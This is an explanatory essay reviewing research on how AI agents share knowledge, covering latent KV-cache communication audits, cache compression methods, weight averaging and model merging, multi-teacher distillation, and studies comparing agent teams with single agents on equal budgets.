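Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, began with a task that the receiver could not do alone. The sender read four invented facts, each linking one made-up name to one made-up word. The receiver saw only a question that named one of the words and asked which of four names went with it. The researchers generated new facts for every question, so no model could have learned them in training. They then used ordinary tests, in which the receiver sees the whole question and can solve it without help. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the invented facts and on questions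 from a medical exam:

| Cache the receiver was given | Invented facts | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| From the right question | 100% | 75.2% |
| With facts that could not answer the question | 23–25% | not applicable |
| From a different question | 11% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |

The first column shows that a cache can carry facts and that the receiver uses them. With the wrong cache, the receiver scored less than the 25% expected from guessing because it relied on the wrong facts. About 64% of its answers would have been right for the other question. The result was similar when the researchers wrote the facts as short paragraphs. Three other models also scored close to 100% with the right cache, and a fifth, Mistral-Nemo, scored 84% to 86%.

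In the medical exam, the receiver scored 14.7 points higher with the cache from the right question than with a cache full of zeros. A cache from the wrong question worked almost as well, so nearly all of the gain came from having any well-formed cache. Someone who compared only the right cache with the zeros might have credited the gain to shared thoughts.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Cheng and colleagues also tested whether their results could rule out a difference of more than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose 2.8 because it is the average gain Zou and colleagues claim for the chain of agents. Cheng and colleagues tested seven combinations of three Qwen3 sizes with school mathematics, school science and the medical exam, and ruled out a difference that large in all of them. The smallest model scored 1.5 points higher on school mathematics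 with the right cache. Mistral-Nemo showed no advantage either, but its results were not precise enough to rule one out.

Cheng and colleagues then tested two other systems with the invented facts. KVComm sent 11 of the 36 layers, and the receiver answered about 32% of the questions correctly with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. Some of the facts got through, but far fewer than with a full cache. C2C translated between two different Qwen models, and the scores were about 23% with either cache, so they detected no transfer. They tested one released version of C2C and do not claim that its gains on other tests are false.

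Cheng and colleagues also put the invented facts directly into the receiver's prompt, and Qwen3-8B again scored 100%. This confirms that the receiver could do the task once it had the facts. The researchers warn against treating the result as a comparison between text and caches. Here they supplied the facts themselves, whereas the sender in a real text team would have to write a message and might leave something out. Four short facts also fit easily into a message, so the experiment cannot show whether a cache would be better than text when the sender knows a great deal.

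Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tried similar swaps on harder mathematics. The smaller of two Qwen3 models solved 15 percentage points more of 60 competition problems when it received messages from the other agents. When the messages were about a different problem, it kept 8.3 points of that gain. Only the other 6.7 points depended on the messages being about the right problem, and with so few problems the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.5. The larger model gained 10 points on 40 problems and kept 8.1 points of that gain with messages about a different problem.

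Messages about the wrong problem still contain the other agents' instructions to plan and criticize, along with some mathematical reasoning. This content might lead the receiver to work more carefully, but neither audit establishes the reason.

Two opposite effects can also partly cancel in an overall score. On school mathematics, Zhang and Emu found that messages lowered the smaller model's score by only 1 point. Messages about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points, so the right content added 5.2. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the right content added 1.5 points for the same model and type of problem. Their estimate is probably more reliable because it comes from five runs of 500 questions instead of three runs of 100.

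Zhang and Emu also had the receiver prepare a message for itself with the same amount of computing. If an identical copy can rebuild the sender's state, its own message should be about as good as the sender's. On school mathematics, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. On the competition problems, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message, although that is a difference of only four answers out of 40. The agents have different instructions, so the sender's message may contain a criticism or a plan that the receiver would not have come up with.

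In most tests of latent communication, every agent gets the same question, so the agents have little to tell one another. A company that divides up a month of work is closer to the case with invented facts, where a cache gives the receiver information it lacks and a written message may omit some of that information.

### Sending only what the receiver needs

A full cache takes up as much of the receiver's context as the text it was computed from. If ten agents have each read 30,000 tokens, a manager that receives all ten caches has 300,000 tokens in its context before it starts work. Dividing up the reading keeps each agent's context small, but sending full caches removes that benefit for the manager.

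Rossi and colleagues ran into this limit in a test where the agents did know different things. Three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a fourth had to answer a question using what they sent. One task was to give the highest elevation in each of the five largest American states. When the three sent their full caches, Qwen3-8B had too little room left to write an answer on any of the tasks.

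Their solution, CacheBack, lets the receiver say what it needs:

1. The receiver sends the question to each of the other agents.
2. Each agent adds the question to the end of its cache and measures how much attention the words of the question pay to each token it has read.
3. It sends only the tokens with the highest scores.

A simple average would miss tokens that matter to only one part of the question. For example, a passage about Texas may matter a lot to the word "states" but not to the rest of the question. CacheBack therefore multiplies the average attention by the square of a number that is larger when the attention comes from a few words.

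Qwen3-8B answered 55.3% of the questions completely correctly with a quarter of the tokens, compared with 40.7% when the agents wrote reports. When 50 tasks ran at once, it typically took 192 seconds instead of 612. Models from three other families gained between 7.3 and 20.7 points at their best settings. The agents that wrote reports had also seen the question, so they knew what the receiver wanted.

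This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can do better than written reports when each has different information. But the advantage does not seem to depend on sending internal states. Rossi and colleagues note that the agents could send the selected tokens and let the receiver rebuild the rest, which would make the messages another 75 times smaller. Apart from a few steps of silent thinking, a CacheBack message is therefore a set of excerpts from the articles, which the agents can choose more quickly than they could write a summary. The agents need their internal states to choose the excerpts, but they could send the excerpts as text.

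The sender has to know what the receiver needs. When Rossi and colleagues replaced the question with an unrelated one and kept a sixteenth of the tokens, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%.

CacheBack also worked in a chain. Four agents each read a quarter of a long document and passed on what seemed relevant from their own part and from the message they had received. Qwen3-8B then answered 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 39.3% when the agents wrote to one another. Its score dropped to 32.7% when each agent kept only one token in 128.

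In *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, Li, An and Du (2026) compress the cache without input from the receiver. They keep 10% to 20% of the cache from each agent's instructions and question, choosing the tokens the agent attended to most while thinking. They then work out what the deleted values contained that the remaining ones do not, and add an average of it to the remaining values. The smaller cache did slightly better than the full one on competition mathematics and on one of two programming tests. It did worse on tests that depend on facts, with the largest drop on graduate-level science questions, where accuracy fell from 39.3% to 34.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that these questions use the prompt as evidence, so any deletion can hurt, while much of a programming prompt is a distraction, but they have not tested this explanation.

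KITE, developed by Zhang and colleagues, keeps all the tokens but sends the cache for only one layer. To choose the layer, they record the receiver's hidden states when it has the full cache. They then repeat the run with one layer at a time and keep the layer that changes those hidden states least. The messages are 28 to 36 times smaller, and accuracy was higher than with the full cache in all 21 combinations of model and test. Adding more layers generally made the results worse. However, KITE beat the teams that exchanged text in only 10 of the 21 combinations.

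LatCom combines messages from several senders before the receiver sees them. Agents working on the same question have many of the same thoughts, so compressing each message separately leaves repetition. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to condense the thoughts of three agents into 64 lists of numbers. Average accuracy was about the same as with full caches, and the team was about 2.5 times as fast. Every organization has to combine reports, and here a trained component does part of that work. The researchers trained it on questions with known answers, and a company would need similar training material for its own decisions.

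The audits make these three methods look less impressive. The researchers tested them on questions that the receiver could also see. If the content of the cache hardly matters on such tests, discarding most of it should do little harm, and may help by disturbing the receiver less. The invented facts would be a harder test. KVComm kept almost a third of the layers and lost most of those facts. KITE chooses its layer differently and might do better, but success on ordinary tests would not show that one layer can convey a month of work.

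### Whether a narrow channel is useful

Patel's footnote about compressing thoughts into discrete symbols is an argument against the high-bandwidth channel the essay otherwise recommends. The symbols don't have to be words in a human language. Patel adds that leaders have to make people keep things simple, because people like to sound clever.

One of the two claims in this argument is that a short message is easier for the receiver to use, and the experiments with compressed caches give it some support. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that the final agent gave to its first choice for each word in a programming test. With the full cache, that probability fell below 50% as the agent wrote, while with a single layer it stayed around 90%. A person given forty complete sets of notes might have similar trouble.

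The other claim is that writing a short message improves the sender's own thinking. An engineer who has to state the cause of a fault in one sentence may discover that they do not know it. A copy that sends its whole cache does not have to summarize its ideas, and it passes on any confusion in them. The compression experiments do not test this claim, because the software shortens the message after the sender has finished writing it.

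Futrell and Hahn's work on the structure of language seems to support Patel, since it traces words and phrases to a limit on human processing. In one simulation, they looked for the best way to describe three coin flips with three symbols. The codes that required the least memory of earlier symbols used a separate symbol for each coin. When two of the coins tended to land the same way, a single "word" for the pair worked better. A language built like this can describe new situations by recombining familiar parts, which would also be useful to AI workers.

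But the limit in this research is on memory for the earlier part of a message, not on bandwidth. Futrell and Hahn point out that codes designed only for brevity usually lack this kind of structure. If AI workers only had to save bits, they might develop abbreviations that are hard to recombine. To get the benefit Patel has in mind, a company would probably have to reward messages that other workers can understand and reuse, whatever their length.

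A narrow channel also forces the sender to decide what to send before anyone knows what the receiver will need. By the time the chief executive needs to know about the unreliable log files, the engineer may have forgotten the details or left the company.

An AI worker can avoid this by sending a short report and keeping its full context in storage. Rossi and colleagues note that an agent can search the same finished work for each new question without redoing the work, although they have not tested how many questions one agent could handle. Storing the transcript would be enough, since an identical copy of the model can rebuild the cache from it. A transcript of 30,000 tokens takes up only 64 kilobytes. The company would also have to keep the model, because a later version would compute a different cache from the same text.

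## Merging what separate copies have learned

Patel's mega-Sundar might do better to learn from its copies through direct changes to its weights, because knowledge stored there doesn't take up room in context the way transcripts do.

Geoffrey Hinton has argued in several talks that digital systems can pool their learning in this way and people cannot. He writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical copies can study different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. In an interview quoted by CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they do this. A sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's lecture summary, *Geoffrey Hinton*. The ratio is ten billion to one, although Stellar Moments,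 another site that summarizes talks, reports a version with a billion bits and a ratio of ten million to one.

In a different talk on Stellar Moments, Hinton illustrates this with a university that has a thousand courses. A thousand students take one course each and keep sharing their connection strengths. After a few years, every student knows the content of all thousand courses.

### What a trillion bits contain

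The trillion bits measure the size of the message, which can be far larger than what the receiver learns from it. Suppose copy A trains on one sentence of 100 bits. Training adjusts nearly every weight a little, so A's weight change is a list of a trillion numbers. Copy B has the same starting weights, so it could compute the same list if A sent only the sentence, just as it could rebuild A's KV cache from a transcript. B therefore learns at most 100 bits from the list.

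If a thousand copies of a model each read a thousandth of a library and combine their weight changes, none of them has to read the rest. Averaging weights could therefore remove the limit on how fast each copy can absorb what the others have learned, which faster messages would not do. Whether it does depends on how much of each copy's learning survives in the average.

### Averaging at every step

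A model learns through many tiny adjustments. In Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton describes a network that assigns a 55% probability that a picture of a bird shows a bird. One training step changes the network's connection strengths, or weights, just enough to raise that probability to, for example, 55.001%. The gradient lists the direction and relative size of the adjustment for every weight.

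In the standard way of training large models, R copies begin each step with the same weights, θ. Each copy i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own examples, and all of them then move to

θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R)/R,

where η sets the size of the step. (The minus sign is there because the gradient, by convention, points towards larger errors.) If every copy has the same number of examples, this average is exactly the gradient that a single copy would have computed from all the examples together, so nothing is lost.

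This case fits Hinton's argument best, and it helps explain how one model can learn from more text than anyone could read. But the copies have identical weights again after every step, so none becomes a specialist. They also have to exchange the whole list at every step, which requires large clusters of chips with very fast connections between them.

### Averaging after a stretch of separate work

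Federated averaging lets copies work apart for longer. Researchers developed it for data that sits on many people's devices and cannot go to one central computer, for reasons of privacy or bandwidth. Each copy starts from the shared weights θ, trains on its own data for H steps, and arrives at its own weights θᵢ. The new shared weights are

θ + η × [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_R − θ)]/R.

If η is 1, this is the average of the copies' weights. If each copy takes only one step, on the same number of examples as the others, it amounts to the standard method.

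DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) adapts this idea to large language models. Copies of the model often train for hundreds of steps between exchanges. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier experiments, with models of up to 10 billion weights, cut communication by a factor of up to 500. With up to eight copies, the resulting model predicted text as well as one trained in the standard way. The number of bits copies exchange is therefore a poor guide to how much they learn from one another.

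According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), combining the copies' changes with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, produces much better models than plain averaging. Copies can also keep training while an update is in transit, with little loss of quality if the delay is short. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between exchanges during training instead of fixing it in advance.

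In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain that quality still falls as the number of copies or the number of steps between exchanges grows, because the copies drift further apart before they combine their changes. They replaced the average with a method that stops a few strong directions of change from dominating the rest. In tests with up to 128 copies, their version did better than DiLoCo, by a margin that grew with the number of copies, and considerably narrowed the gap to the standard method.

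These are favourable conditions for averaging, because every copy is learning the same task from a different part of the same collection of text. But copies of an AI worker working in payments, deliveries and law would learn different things.

### When two useful changes cancel

To combine such specialists, researchers often use task vectors. If θ₀ is the original model and θₜ is the same model after fine-tuning on task t, the task vector is the difference between them, τₜ = θₜ − θ₀. Task arithmetic adds these differences to the original model:

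θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ),

where k is the number of specialists and λ is a number that the researchers tune. Horoi and colleagues point out that a basic DiLoCo exchange is the same calculation, with λ equal to η/R. The difference is that DiLoCo repeats it many times, whereas a company that merges finished specialists usually does it once.

A toy model with two weights shows why this matters. Both weights start at zero, and the model multiplies its two inputs by the weights and adds the results. Copy A has to learn to answer 5 when the inputs are 2 and 1. Copy B has to learn to answer −5 when the inputs are 2 and −1. Ordinary training takes A's weights to (2, 1) and B's to (−2, 1), and each copy then gets its own task right. But their changes to the first weight, +2 and −2, cancel when they are combined:

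| Model | Weights | Answer to A's task (should be 5) | Answer to B's task (should be −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Copy A | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Copy B | (−2, 1) | −3 | −5 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of both changes | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| One model trained on both tasks | (0, 5) | 5 | −5 |

A model can do both tasks perfectly, but merging the copies once does not produce that model. Training did not raise the second weight above 1 in either copy, because the first weight contributed most of the performance.

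Repeated merging does find it. If both copies start again from the average, train on their own tasks and merge once more, each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten rounds, the answers are about 4.5 and −4.5. But each copy has to save its examples and keep training on them, and a worker that has finished a job and moved on may not do that.

TIES, a widely used merging method, is meant to resolve conflicts like this one. It discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining increases and decreases separately and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If A's change to the first weight were slightly larger than B's, TIES would keep A's and drop B's. The merged weights would be about (2, 1), which is good for A, but B's answer would be 3 instead of −5, further off than before any training. Another method,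 DARE, deletes a random share of each specialist's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

### Merging more and more specialists

Averaging also dilutes whatever only one specialist knows. Suppose each of k task vectors consists of a part m that all the specialists have in common and a part uᵢ that only specialist i has. The average is

θ₀ + m + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)/k.

Averaging the vectors of k specialists keeps the part they share in full, but only 1/k of the part unique to each. If a thousand copies merge and only one has investigated the payment fault, the part unique to that copy shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Adding the vectors instead would keep that part at full size but make the shared part a thousand times too large.

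The early large-scale evidence was mixed. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues merged two to eight specialists made from Google's PaLM-2 models, which had 1 to 64 billion weights. They scored each merged model on its specialists' tasks, where 1 means it did as well as the specialists. For the 8-billion-weight model, the score fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. When the specialists came from a version already trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. On tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, merging more than six large specialists worked better than training one model on all the specialists' tasks.

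Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The specialists covered nine fields of mathematics, science and programming. The average prediction error followed the formula

L + A/(k + b),

where L is the error that remains however many specialists join, A sets how much merging can gain, and b is a small correction. Both L and A depend on the size of the model. Merging five specialists typically brought 85% of the improvement available from all nine, and six brought 90%.

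Such curves measure the average error over many fields, so they don't necessarily show that knowledge has been pooled successfully. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' mathematical explanation, adding specialists evens out the differences between their changes, and the limit L depends on the average change. This is what one would expect if merging mainly preserves what the specialists have in common. The specialists in the controlled experiments had a good deal in common because they all learned from solutions written by a single model, DeepSeek-R1.

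Gains on specific tests level off early too. Wang, Xu and colleagues combined between two and ten add-ons in *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025), using a method that searches for good mixtures. The mixture's score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8% with two add-ons to 15.8% with four, then fell to 15.4% with ten. The score on a common-sense test peaked at 71.1% with six.

The averages can hide a complete failure on one task. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned models on eight language tasks and merged the eight specialists. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the specialist and then of the merged model for four of these tasks. The models are three sizes of Qwen2.5, merged by plain averaging:

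| Task | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 95.4 → 93.7 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 97.1 → 95.1 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 89.5 → 75.5 | 88.0 → 74.0 | 90.4 → 78.2 |
| Whether two questions ask the same thing | 84.2 → 62.6 | 88.0 → 63.2 | 88.7 → 62.4 |
| Whether a reading of a pronoun is right | 73.2 → 38.0 | 78.9 → 19.7 | 84.5 → 12.7 |

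The merged model still judges film reviews almost as well as the specialist, but it does worse than guessing on the pronoun questions. Merged models may still have the knowledge needed for some of the tasks they fail. On the matching questions, five merging methods gave the 7-billion-weight model exactly the same score, 63.2%, which suggests the merged models were giving the same answer almost every time.

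Cao and colleagues found that the choice of tasks mattered far more than the merging method. The best predictor of failure was how differently the specialists represented things in their hidden states, while direct conflicts between their weight changes predicted very little. In a second test, they merged 25 random groups of eight add-ons for a 7-billion-weight model. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists on every task.

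Using larger models did not reliably reduce the average loss. It rose with size in the Qwen2.5 models, from 13.7% to 19.0%, but fell in another family, from 29.0% to 20.0%. Yadav and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models merge more easily may therefore depend on the model family and the tasks.

More elaborate methods have not solved the problem either. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) took twelve existing fine-tuned versions of each of four models and compared the merged results on sixteen tests. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the original and all twelve versions. TIES and several newer methods brought no gain. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) instead adjusts each specialist before the merge so that its changes have less effect on the other specialists' tasks. This improved the merged models in tests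 with both images and language.

How long the copies train separately also matters. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), language specialists scored 78.2% after 256 training steps and 81.9% after 2,048. But models merged from the longer-trained specialists scored at least 2.4 points lower than those merged from the shorter-trained ones, with every merging method tested. A company that lets its AI workers become very good at separate jobs may therefore find them harder to merge.

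### Learning from the specialists' feedback

By 2026, several developers had turned to distillation to combine specialists. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that reports on leading models, including ones from DeepSeek and NVIDIA, describe a form called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and that the gains from merging weights are less reliable in large language models. The method works as follows:

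1. The developers train several specialists separately, for example in mathematics, programming and following instructions.
2. A single student model attempts a task and writes its own answer.
3. The specialist for that kind of task computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

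At each point in the answer, let p(v) be the probability that the student gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the specialist gives to it. The training reduces

Σᵥ p(v) × log₂(p(v)/q(v)),

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the student is undecided between "timeout" and "duplicate" as the cause of a fault, at 50% each, while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The sum is then about 0.74 bits, and it falls to zero as the student adopts the specialist's probabilities. Because the student practises on its own answers, it gets feedback on the mistakes that it actually makes.

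The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers preferred this to merging because averaging weights or adding task vectors often improves a model in one field while making it worse in another, which they call a see-saw effect. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives reasons against two other alternatives. Training one model on every field at once means reconciling competing changes, and training it on one field after another may make the result depend on the order.

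These projects use few specialists. KAT-Coder has five and MNN-Pocket has four. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and long tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven, and its specialists return only one number for each token the student writes. That is far less data than a trillion weight changes, but it is enough to train the student.

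Hinton presents distillation as the slow way to share knowledge. People teach one another by producing words for others to imitate, and he calls education "a slow and painful process". AI developers still choose a version of distillation when models have learned different things. Each specialist model has to comment on thousands of the student model's attempts, so the student still has to work to absorb what the specialists have learned.

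Distillation has its own kinds of interference. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that, at three model sizes, a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. The student with several teachers gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage because the feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as the feedback on mathematics and dominated training. Scaling down the instruction-following feedback helped.

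A student can also lose old skills as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. NVIDIA's developers dealt with this by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for subjects that no specialist covered. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a similar remedy and also starts by merging the specialists' weights, so that the student begins closer to its teachers. This helps because a specialist's feedback becomes less reliable when the student's answers are very unlike its own. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) therefore investigates repeated merging, to keep the student and teachers close throughout training.

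### The dispute over whether fine-tunes combine

The writer Gwern Branwen and a critic argued online about whether copies of one model could share everything they learn. Branwen argues that fine-tuning is only more training, and that training already combines updates from thousands of machines. People speak of training one AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, although hundreds of copies contributed to it. The machines are always slightly out of sync, and the only question is how much this reduces efficiency.

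The critic replied that those machines learn from similar batches of the same data. Fine-tuning a model for one job slightly worsens its performance at others, so nobody could merge a million models with different specialities into one model of the same size that does everything equally well.

The experiments support Branwen when copies synchronize often, and the critic when copies have worked apart for a long time on different tasks. In the toy model, training on both tasks together finds weights that work for both, but a single merge at the end fails. Hinton's thousand students are an example of Branwen's case because they keep sharing as they learn. The critic's objection would apply if they averaged their brains only once, at graduation.

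The critic also argues that because a model has a limited number of weights, what it learns about one subject may leave less room for another. Frequent synchronization would not remove that limit. The critic expects a model with 70 billion weights to predict gene sequences better if it trains only on them than if it also trains on a huge collection of computer code. Branwen doubts this and sees it as a common prejudice in favour of small specialists. Hinton told Mounk that the largest models have to fit trillions of bits of knowledge into about a trillion connections, which suggests that space is scarce. Merging experiments cannot easily settle the matter, because a merged model may fail from interference long before it runs out of room.

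Branwen accepts that a model trained only on proteins might be unable to share updates with one trained only on code, but thinks that copies within each family could still share updates with each other. A company would then have several pools of shared knowledge instead of one, and would need some other way to pass knowledge between them.

### Sending hard cases to a central learner

Branwen also proposes a design that avoids merging millions of separately trained models. The copies do their ordinary work without changing their weights. Once in tens of thousands of steps, a copy comes across something new or difficult and sends a few kilobytes of text about it to a central learner, which runs on a few thousand chips. The central learner trains continually on these cases and sends out weight updates, which Branwen expects to be megabytes in size. No copy would normally be more than a few hours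 behind.

The messages would be easy to handle. If a million copies each sent one 4-kilobyte note a day, the notes would total 4 gigabytes, or roughly a billion tokens. OpenAI's 10,000 agents used about 35 times as many tokens a day on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Only the hard cases go to the central learner, just as employees in Garicano's model of a firm pass only hard problems to managers. A manager's answer reaches only the employee who asked, whereas an update from the central learner reaches every copy. Because one model trains on all the cases together, there are no separately learned changes that could cancel each other out.

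The central learner could still forget old skills as it learns new ones, so it would have to keep practising the old ones. Like the engineer writing the one-page report, a copy also has to notice that a case is worth reporting and describe it well in a few kilobytes. If a copy does not realize that the unreliable log files matter, the central learner will never learn about them.

Another participant argued that most experience does not need to go into the weights. A copy that searches one part of a problem and finds nothing can report this in a few words. An occasional fine-tune, perhaps once an hour, could then teach the copies the few things they should all memorize.

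The model reports from 2026 describe a slower process than either proposal. When the developers of Beam, Motif 3, KAT-Coder and MNN-Pocket combine their specialists, the student practises on sets of tasks sorted by field. It learns in batches during development and does not draw on what running copies discovered at work that day. If an AI worker finds the cause of a payment fault on Monday, other copies can have its notes, transcript or a new skill file on Tuesday, but their weights will usually stay the same until the company fine-tunes the model or the developer releases a new one.

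## What still limits teams of AI agents

Until their weights next change, AI workers have to share what they learn by sending messages, much as people do. Most teams of AI agents send these messages as text. Developers often report that such teams do better than a single agent, but a team of five also writes at least five times as much, and a single agent would probably improve too if it could write that much. To find out what the messages contribute, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computation.

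### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses an experiment by Choi and colleagues to show how much the measured effect of debate depends on what it is compared with. Across 14 combinations of model and test, one agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among the answers the five had written before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Debate therefore gained 4.5 points over the single answer but lost about 3 points against the vote. If a question and an answer are equally long, two rounds of debate among five agents also use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

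Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies also found that teams scored lower, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, than a single agent that could answer repeatedly or had a matching budget. Teams did worse in eight of the nine studies, which appear to include the next two described here.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C, and Y the right answer. Then

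I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A single agent could always write the same messages to itself and answer from them, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's. The proof assumes that one agent can see everything and makes full use of it. Real models often overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when this gets bad enough.

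One study tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, and limited the tokens each system could use for reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0%, a debate 38.0%, and a chain of agents 37.6%. With only 100 tokens the teams scored higher, but the models could hardly reason with so few.

A single agent can also get some of the benefits of team discussion. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models trained only to reason accurately start writing out arguments between different points of view, and that this accounts for part of their advantage on hard problems.

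Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that required agents to use tools and react to what they found. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a last step joins their results. A centralized team has a coordinator, a decentralized team lets all agents talk to each other, and a hybrid team combines the two. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total computation the same in all 260 combinations of model, task and team.

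| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

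The average change was −0.3%, but it varied greatly between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the official filings and a third could study the effects on operations. A coordinator could then combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

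Kim and colleagues found that teams add little once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. More communication did not help much. Hybrid teams took 44 turns on average, compared with 28 for centralized teams and 7 for a single agent, and were no more successful than the centralized teams. Extrapolating from teams of up to four, Kim and colleagues predict 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten.

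These results come from models released in 2025, working with very small budgets that averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Messages quickly use up a budget of that size. OpenAI's agents averaged 13 million tokens each on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the same overhead might matter much less there.

### What teams gain from separate contexts

Some jobs are too large for one agent's context window. Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent plans the work and usually starts three to five others, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. Willison's post *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's report that the team did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test. For example, when asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent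 searched slowly and failed.

Anthropic did not give its single agents and teams equal computation. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams used about fifteen times as many. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Separate contexts were still useful because each agent could hold only 200,000 tokens. Anthropic found teams a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* reports that Anthropic considers coding harder to divide than research.

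Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum and were told to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone, each on a part of the code chosen in advance, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were in places where the solo agents had not been told to look, and without those the two methods were about equally efficient. But the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws. The team had also built its own tools, and its members had specialized in different kinds of flaw. This suggests that communication changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they searched.

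### When each agent has part of the evidence

If every agent has read the same material, messages between them cannot add information about the answer, though they may help the agents think. But workers in a company usually know different things. Psychologists study groups like this with "hidden profile" tests, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know.

Imagine four agents choosing between two job candidates, Adams and Bell. All four know the same three points in Bell's favour, and each knows one point in Adams's favour that the others don't. If all the points count equally, each agent would favour Bell based on what it knows, even though together they know four points for Adams and only three for Bell.

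Anthropic ran 400 such tests per model, in which four copies of the model chose between two options in a hiring, investment or property decision. Groups of its Claude Mythos 5 model chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts that all four copies knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

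Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with four options, using a model with public weights. The agents that debated did worse than random guessing and worse than agents that received messages with the wrong content.

In both tests the agents could talk freely, and the missing facts would have fitted into a few sentences, so a lack of bandwidth cannot explain these failures. The improvement with Mythos 5 shows that better models can overcome much of the problem using ordinary text.

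### Which failures a wider channel would fix

Bandwidth also plays a small role in the largest study of failures in agent teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 records of seven systems at work. Withheld information made up 0.85% of the failures and ignored messages 1.9%. Agents also disobeyed the task description, didn't ask when something was unclear and didn't check the result. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better communication protocols are often not enough.

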